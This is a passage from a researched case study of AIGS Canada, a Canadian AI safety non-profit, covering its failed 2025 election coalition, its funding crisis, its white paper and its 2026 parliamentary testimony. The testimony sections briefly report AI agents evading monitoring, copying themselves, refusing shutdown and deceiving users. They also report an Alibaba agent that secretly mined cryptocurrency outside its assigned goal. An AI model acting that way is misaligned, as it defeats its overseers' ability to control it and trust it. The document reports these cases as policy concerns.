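He says that the coalition failed to get public attention, and the available coverage supports him. The English coverage consists of Nichol's interview in a lifestyle magazine. In French, the Quebec site TVRM (2025) ran a version of the press release that attributed the poll results to the coalition's own polls, whereas the English release linked to outside sources. AIGS Canada lists no news between the release of 30 January and an interview with The Canadian Press the following October. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Nichol's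 interview, and newspaper or broadcast archives may hold other items. But AIGS Canada had advertised its appearance on *The National*, so it is unlikely to have left out another one.

Tessari L'Allié attributes the failure to the early election, Donald Trump's dominance of the news, a communications contractor that underperformed, and his own lack of time.

The dates support the first. According to Baker McKenzie's *An Election Is Looming* (2025), the Liberals chose Mark Carney to replace Trudeau on 9 March, and the election followed on 28 April. The coalition had exactly three months between its launch and the vote, but the organisers had planned for most of a year. Trudeau had announced his resignation on 6 January, three weeks before the launch, so the organisers knew that one of the two leaders in their forecast was leaving and could have prepared for an earlier vote. They may have had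 no better option by then, with four events arranged and only one full-time worker to change the plans.

The second reason is partly right. Trump took office eight days before the launch, and Tessari L'Allié recalls that the election became a contest over who could best stand up to him, which overshadowed even the cost of living. But AI still came up in the campaign. Four days before the vote, *The Conservatives and Liberals offer totally different visions for AI* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that the result could change federal AI funding by several billion dollars. The Conservatives proposed to cut C$2.28 billion from existing programmes, and the Liberals promised billions for new digital infrastructure. CHCH's *Experts call on parties to weigh in on AI policy* covered a report in which the consulting firm Deloitte asked for a real election debate about the government's approach to AI.

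Journalists gave AI some coverage, but these stories were about investment, adoption and Canada's competitive strengths. Technology executives told Hemmadi that new programmes should include requirements to buy Canadian. The confrontation with Trump probably made such stories more attractive, but it had no obvious connection to a warning that machines might escape human control. The proposed Conservative cut was almost as large as the spending that the coalition had criticised in January, yet there is no sign that the coalition gained publicity from the parties' disagreement.

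His complaint about the contractor is harder to judge. AIGS Canada relied heavily on the contractor to get into the news, and Tessari L'Allié says the results were especially poor in the English-language media. He has not named the firm, and its account is not public. One full interview in English and one reprinted release in French are too few to show a difference between the languages. The announcement also gave reporters little to write about. AIGS Canada dated it two days after the launch events, too late to bring anyone to them. It presented the coalition as a rallying point for individuals and organisations, but named no member organisation other than AIGS Canada, and its only spokesperson was Tessari L'Allié. He told Nichol that partnerships with other organisations were still to come. If a union or a professional association had taken part, the launch might have made the news even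 with a mediocre contractor.

That supports his fourth reason, that he was stretched too thin and also underperformed. Besides directing AIGS Canada, he was the coalition's spokesperson and hosted its Ottawa launch. Recruiting partners takes many conversations over several months, and he had already spent five months of the previous year looking for sponsors. The early election and Trump made it very unlikely that AI safety would become a major election issue, however well the campaign was run. But the lack of partners and staff better explains why the coalition attracted so little notice in its first weeks, before Carney had called the election.

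AIGS Canada had got the *National* interview a year earlier without any such campaign, after signing a letter on a subject that already interested journalists. For an organisation of its size, contributing to an existing story may have been a more realistic way to get attention than creating one. In 2026, though, AIGS Canada was planning to relaunch the coalition under a volunteer.

### The grants that did not come

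In mid-2025 funders rejected a series of important grant applications from AIGS Canada. Tessari L'Allié attributes this largely to the group being able to apply for grants only for its non-political work. He has not published the applications or named the funders, so outsiders cannot check how much this restriction mattered compared with other possible reasons, such as the coalition's poor results.

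AIGS Canada existed mainly to influence the federal government, and it had spent the winter trying to influence an election. It could seek grants for a course, an event or some research, but these would not ordinarily pay its director to meet MPs. A funder might also hesitate to pay for one activity at an organisation that could not cover its basic costs. Because AIGS Canada refused foreign money, it also had fewer funders to apply to.

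The charity rules, loosened in 2018, allow policy work, but a foundation that prefers to avoid controversy can be more cautious than the law requires. An organisation that had just tried to make its cause a central election issue was easy for such a foundation to turn down.

Tessari L'Allié kept explaining AI policy to anyone interested, including at an event called *AI Governance and Safety*, where he was to discuss the new government's national AI strategy. His donors had already given more than they could comfortably afford, and this time they could not cover the shortfall.

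## September 2025 to December 2026: near closure, recovery and a higher profile

On 1 September 2025, AIGS Canada had nothing in its bank account and owed a contractor C$4,000. Tessari L'Allié could not lend it any more because he had no money left and his credit cards were at their limits. Over the summer, he and Gordon Vala-Webb, the chair of the board, had decided that if AIGS Canada had to close, it would first finish a new white paper. They appealed to donors one last time to fund the paper, and the appeal raised C$20,000 the next day.

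Donors gave another C$20,000 over the following weeks. AIGS Canada ended 2025 with revenue of C$80,000, double the 2024 total, about half of which arrived after 1 September. When Tessari L'Allié wrote his account, some months into 2026, donors had given or pledged C$150,000 for that year. He is the only source for these figures, and no published accounts have turned up to confirm them.

He describes C$150,000 as enough for a minimum of stability but not for a team, and himself as the one underpaid member of staff. Even a second modest salary might have been hard to sustain, because AIGS Canada also had running costs and had needed last-minute gifts to rescue it two summers in a row. One good year of pledges would not assure someone leaving a job for a permanent post that the money would still be there the next year.

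### A plan for a different prime minister

The directors had built the Coalition for Responsible AI because they believed neither Poilievre nor Trudeau would act without pressure from voters. Then Carney won the election. Tessari L'Allié noted Carney's experience managing global crises and concluded from Carney's book on values that he cared more about arguments than public sentiment. A well-made plan that reached Carney through advisers he trusted might therefore achieve more than a campaign.

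A book is weak evidence of how its author will govern, and the conclusion was convenient for a group that could no longer afford a campaign. The white paper was still a sensible choice because it needed updating anyway, cost little, and gave donors a specific project to fund.

AIGS Canada (2025) released it on 21 October. Tessari L'Allié (2025), in *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, asked the federal government to do four things by the end of September 2026:

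1. Set up a permanent task force on AGI, chaired by the prime minister, and involve key ministers, opposition leaders and provincial premiers.
2. Start global talks on AGI and host a summit by early 2026.
3. Make Canada more resilient, for example by building domestic computing power, protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for a fall in income tax revenue.
4. Consult the public across the country on the main decisions about AGI.

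He reasoned that Canada could not protect itself alone, because people everywhere would be at risk if any country lost control of such a system. He argued that Canada could act as a neutral broker because it had a good reputation and was unlikely to build AGI first. He left open whether the world should pause development. A global pause would need more cooperation and enforcement than any in history, he wrote, and a country that paused alone would be vulnerable to those that did not.

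The press release led with a warning that the government might have less than 18 months to act, or until about April 2027. In the paper, he wrote that leading companies could succeed in one to three years, so the headline used the early part of a wide range.

The paper came out at a lucky moment, just after the government opened a 30-day public consultation on a new national AI strategy. According to Research Money's *The Short Report* (2026), more than 11,000 people took part, and the 28 members of an official task force wrote 32 reports. Much of the discussion was commercial, covering access to capital, Canadian computing power and a domestic market for Canadian products. Participants raised risks including bias, privacy, job losses and environmental damage, but Research Money does not list losing control of superintelligence among the themes. The Logic (2026) reported that the government's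 advisers disagreed on whether to make new rules at all, and that some civil society groups thought Ottawa was consulting the wrong people.

The resulting strategy, AI for All, had a similar emphasis. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Carney government announces national AI strategy* lists the strategy's headline promises as 250,000 jobs and $200 billion in economic growth. Protecting Canadians is also one of the strategy's six areas of action, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

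### Six invitations to testify

AIGS Canada had more success with Parliament. It used some of the new money to temporarily take on a part-time outreach coordinator, who made sure that hundreds of emails and follow-ups reached the relevant MPs. Tessari L'Allié says this led to dozens of meetings, which in turn led to six invitations to testify before committees. He has not listed the meetings. Three of the six hearings are traceable: the Commons heritage committee in October 2025, on AI in the creative industries, the ethics committee in January 2026, and the industry committee in March. He also counts Senate appearances, so at least one of the other three was probably there.

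The outreach can't explain all of this. AIGS Canada posted news of its heritage committee appearance on 27 October, six days after releasing the white paper. The ethics committee had adopted the motion for its AI study on 17 September, before the paper existed. MPs were already looking for witnesses, and the emails and meetings probably helped AIGS Canada become one.

On 26 January he was the only witness for the first hour of the ethics committee's meeting because bad roads had delayed the other. He presented the four recommendations and urged Canada to prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). He said the world eventually recovers from a nuclear meltdown but might not get a second chance with AI that is smarter than people.

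Most members preferred to discuss harm AI was already causing. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked what evidence justified urgent action and how to avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié replied that scams, cyberattacks and suicides linked to chatbots were early warnings, but did not in themselves justify a whole-of-government response. Barrett concluded that Parliament might have to deal with those problems first. Others asked about children's AI companions, labels on AI content, unemployment and data centres' water use. Leslie Church, a Liberal who had read the white paper, asked which capabilities Tessari L'Allié wanted to ban. He named systems that refuse to shut down, deceive their users, or copy or modify themselves without permission.

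Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois pressed Tessari L'Allié hardest on superintelligence, asking why countries shouldn't negotiate a global ban if nobody understood how these systems worked. Tessari L'Allié agreed that governments should put development on hold until people knew how to do it safely. If companies in downtown Montreal were building a nuclear technology that endangered everyone nearby, he said, "We would be sending in the police to stop them." This position was stronger than the one he had taken in the white paper three months earlier, though he still thought every country would have to take part. When Thériault asked about the 18 months, Tessari L'Allié answered that Canada might have 20 years, but that a responsible government had to prepare for the shortest plausible timeline.

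He went further on 9 March, when he called AI development a national security emergency and asked for an immediate moratorium on the latest AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), he said that some agents could now evade monitoring or copy themselves, abilities he had recommended banning in his advice on the AI and Data Act. One of his examples was an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that had secretly mined cryptocurrency although its engineers had given it an unrelated goal.

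Six weeks earlier, he had told the ethics committee that the white paper called for little new regulation because software changed too fast, and had advised members to concentrate on simple measures. He explained the change by saying that AI had improved sharply since December. That is a reason for more urgency, but it does not resolve his earlier objection to a country acting alone. A Canadian moratorium could limit the use of agents in Canada while companies elsewhere kept improving them. He presented the moratorium as one of several defences, together with monitoring, shutdown procedures and emergency exercises.

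At that hearing, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, agreed with him that very capable models carried serious risks of loss of control. Duvenaud had led a team at Anthropic that tested whether its AI could pursue hidden aims. When Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, asked both men about the task force chaired by the prime minister, Duvenaud said he had not thought much about it, but that the government would need experts on call.

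A video of one of the hearings became AIGS Canada's most visible success, with 2.3 million views and 119,000 likes on Instagram by Tessari L'Allié's count. The committee appearance cost almost nothing and reached far more people than the coalition's months of public outreach.

### Did the government take its advice?

AIGS Canada claims that the government adopted the top recommendation from both its 2023 and 2024 white papers. Tessari L'Allié adds that few other organisations were asking for these measures.

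The 2024 claim is half right. In that paper, AIGS Canada recommended a ministry of AI with a direct voice in cabinet, separate from the innovation department, which had the conflicting jobs of promoting AI and regulating it. On 13 May 2025, less than a year later, Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. The appointment gave the AI portfolio a voice in cabinet, but Solomon did not get a separate department, so the conflict remains. Ivey Business School's *Securing Canada's AI Future* (2025) places the deputy minister for his portfolio, Mark Schaan, in the innovation department. That department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also announced Solomon's October 2026 visit to London in *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

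The 2023 claim is weaker because AIGS Canada's top recommendation then was an expert team inside the Privy Council Office, and no such team has come to light. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Policy*, the office co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, but that does not amount to a permanent team. The government also funded an AI safety institute in its 2024 budget. AIGS Canada knew about the institute when it wrote the 2024 paper and still made a new ministry its top recommendation.

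The most likely explanation is that AIGS Canada counts Solomon's appointment twice. It had proposed a ministry with the same tasks as the earlier team, so his appointment could seem to fulfil the recommendations of both papers.

No known public statement by the government credits AIGS Canada with the idea. The United Arab Emirates had appointed an AI minister in 2017, so Carney's advisers had other models. The new government also wanted different things from the post. Tessari L'Allié wrote in the 2025 paper that its focus was on using AI to strengthen the economy. Some people in Parliament did read his group's work. A former adviser to a senator interested in AI, replying online to Tessari L'Allié's account, recalled coming across the group's work on the job and assuming that AIGS Canada was bigger. This supports the claim that AIGS Canada informed the debate, but not the stronger claim that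 it changed how the government is organized.

The government later moved towards the 2025 paper's second recommendation. In September 2026 Solomon said he had discussed a new AI safety organisation with his foreign counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. His own career is the obvious source of that idea, since he once chaired the Financial Stability Board. On 9 November Canada joined an international declaration, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). By then many people wanted something similar. In June, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (Nichols, 2026) had reported that some experts thought Canada could lead such a group.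 There is no sign that Carney set up the AGI task force by the paper's deadline.

### Competition in Ottawa

ControlAI, a London-based non-profit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, arrived in Ottawa after AIGS Canada and quickly reached more politicians. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators, over a quarter of Parliament, in just over nine months. Samuel Buteau, who leads its Canadian work and previously worked with Bengio on AI safety, met 34 of them in February 2026 alone. ControlAI says no other non-profit's entire Canadian staff met as many that month. It has testified before two Senate committees and two Commons committees, including the ethics and industry committees.

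ControlAI reported these numbers itself, and Tessari L'Allié is the source for the "dozens of meetings", which may include several with the same person. Even so, the gap is probably real. AIGS Canada has been active for longer and has made seven committee appearances since 2024, but its director also has to raise money, write policy and look after volunteers, while ControlAI had someone whose main job was to brief lawmakers.

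ControlAI also makes few enough requests for an MP to remember after one meeting. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, testified in the second hour of the January ethics hearing and asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, build a coalition of countries for an international ban, and prohibit its development in Canada. Gabriel Alfour, who helped found ControlAI, had appeared at an earlier House of Commons hearing in the same study. AIGS Canada's programme also covers taxes, jobs, computing power and public consultation, which makes it more useful to an MP who worries about unemployment but harder to campaign on.

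The founders had refused foreign money partly because they feared it would damage their credibility in Ottawa. ControlAI, a foreign organisation, has since gained a great deal of access there, so they seem to have overestimated how much foreign funding would matter to MPs deciding whom to meet. They may still prove right about the risk, because trust in a public fight over legislation is harder to get than access.

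### The people in charge

In November 2025, AIGS Canada listed seven team members and seven directors. Two people were on both lists.

| Person | Role in the team | Role on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Wyatt Tessari L'Allié | Founder and executive director | Director |
| Kathrin Gardhouse | Policy lead | Secretary |
| Gordon Vala-Webb | None | Chair |
| Sarah Hamel | None | Treasurer |
| Fraser Green | None | Director |
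| Evan Murphy | None | Director |
| Timothy Yeung | None | Director |
| Jasmine Boucley | Outreach coordinator | None |
| Peter Carscadden | Events lead | None |
| Dylan Ferris | Tech lead | None |
| Suchet Mittal | Research analyst | None |
| Christopher Tiller | Volunteer manager | None |

Deepy Sur and Geoff White had left the board since December 2023. Five of the seven directors were not on the team, so they could outvote the two who were. This matters because the founder is the organisation's only permanent employee and its main public voice. Peter Bart Reiner had joined Shah, Castets-Renard and Gibney as an adviser, and McKee was no longer listed.

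By the time Tessari L'Allié wrote his account, Dalia Ezzat, a communications expert, had volunteered to plan AIGS Canada's publicity. Shivangi Pandey was preparing to relaunch the Coalition for Responsible AI later in 2026 "with a new vision". In November 2025, AIGS Canada had described the coalition as on pause and said it was open to partners. No announcement of a relaunch, or of a second permanent employee, had turned up by early December 2026, though a small volunteer project like the coalition could have restarted without attracting notice.

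The public debate that the coalition had tried to start began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of several leading AI companies then called for slower development. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) describes the response in Canada. Solomon welcomed the growing appetite for regulation but did not directly answer when asked whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to develop a safer form of AI. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that estimates of the chance of extinction were guesses presented as measurements.

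AIGS Canada made no known public contribution to that autumn's debate. It may have briefed officials or spoken to local media, but the last hearing it is known to have taken part in was in March. The news developed within days in September, and AIGS Canada still relied on one employee and volunteers with a few spare hours a week.
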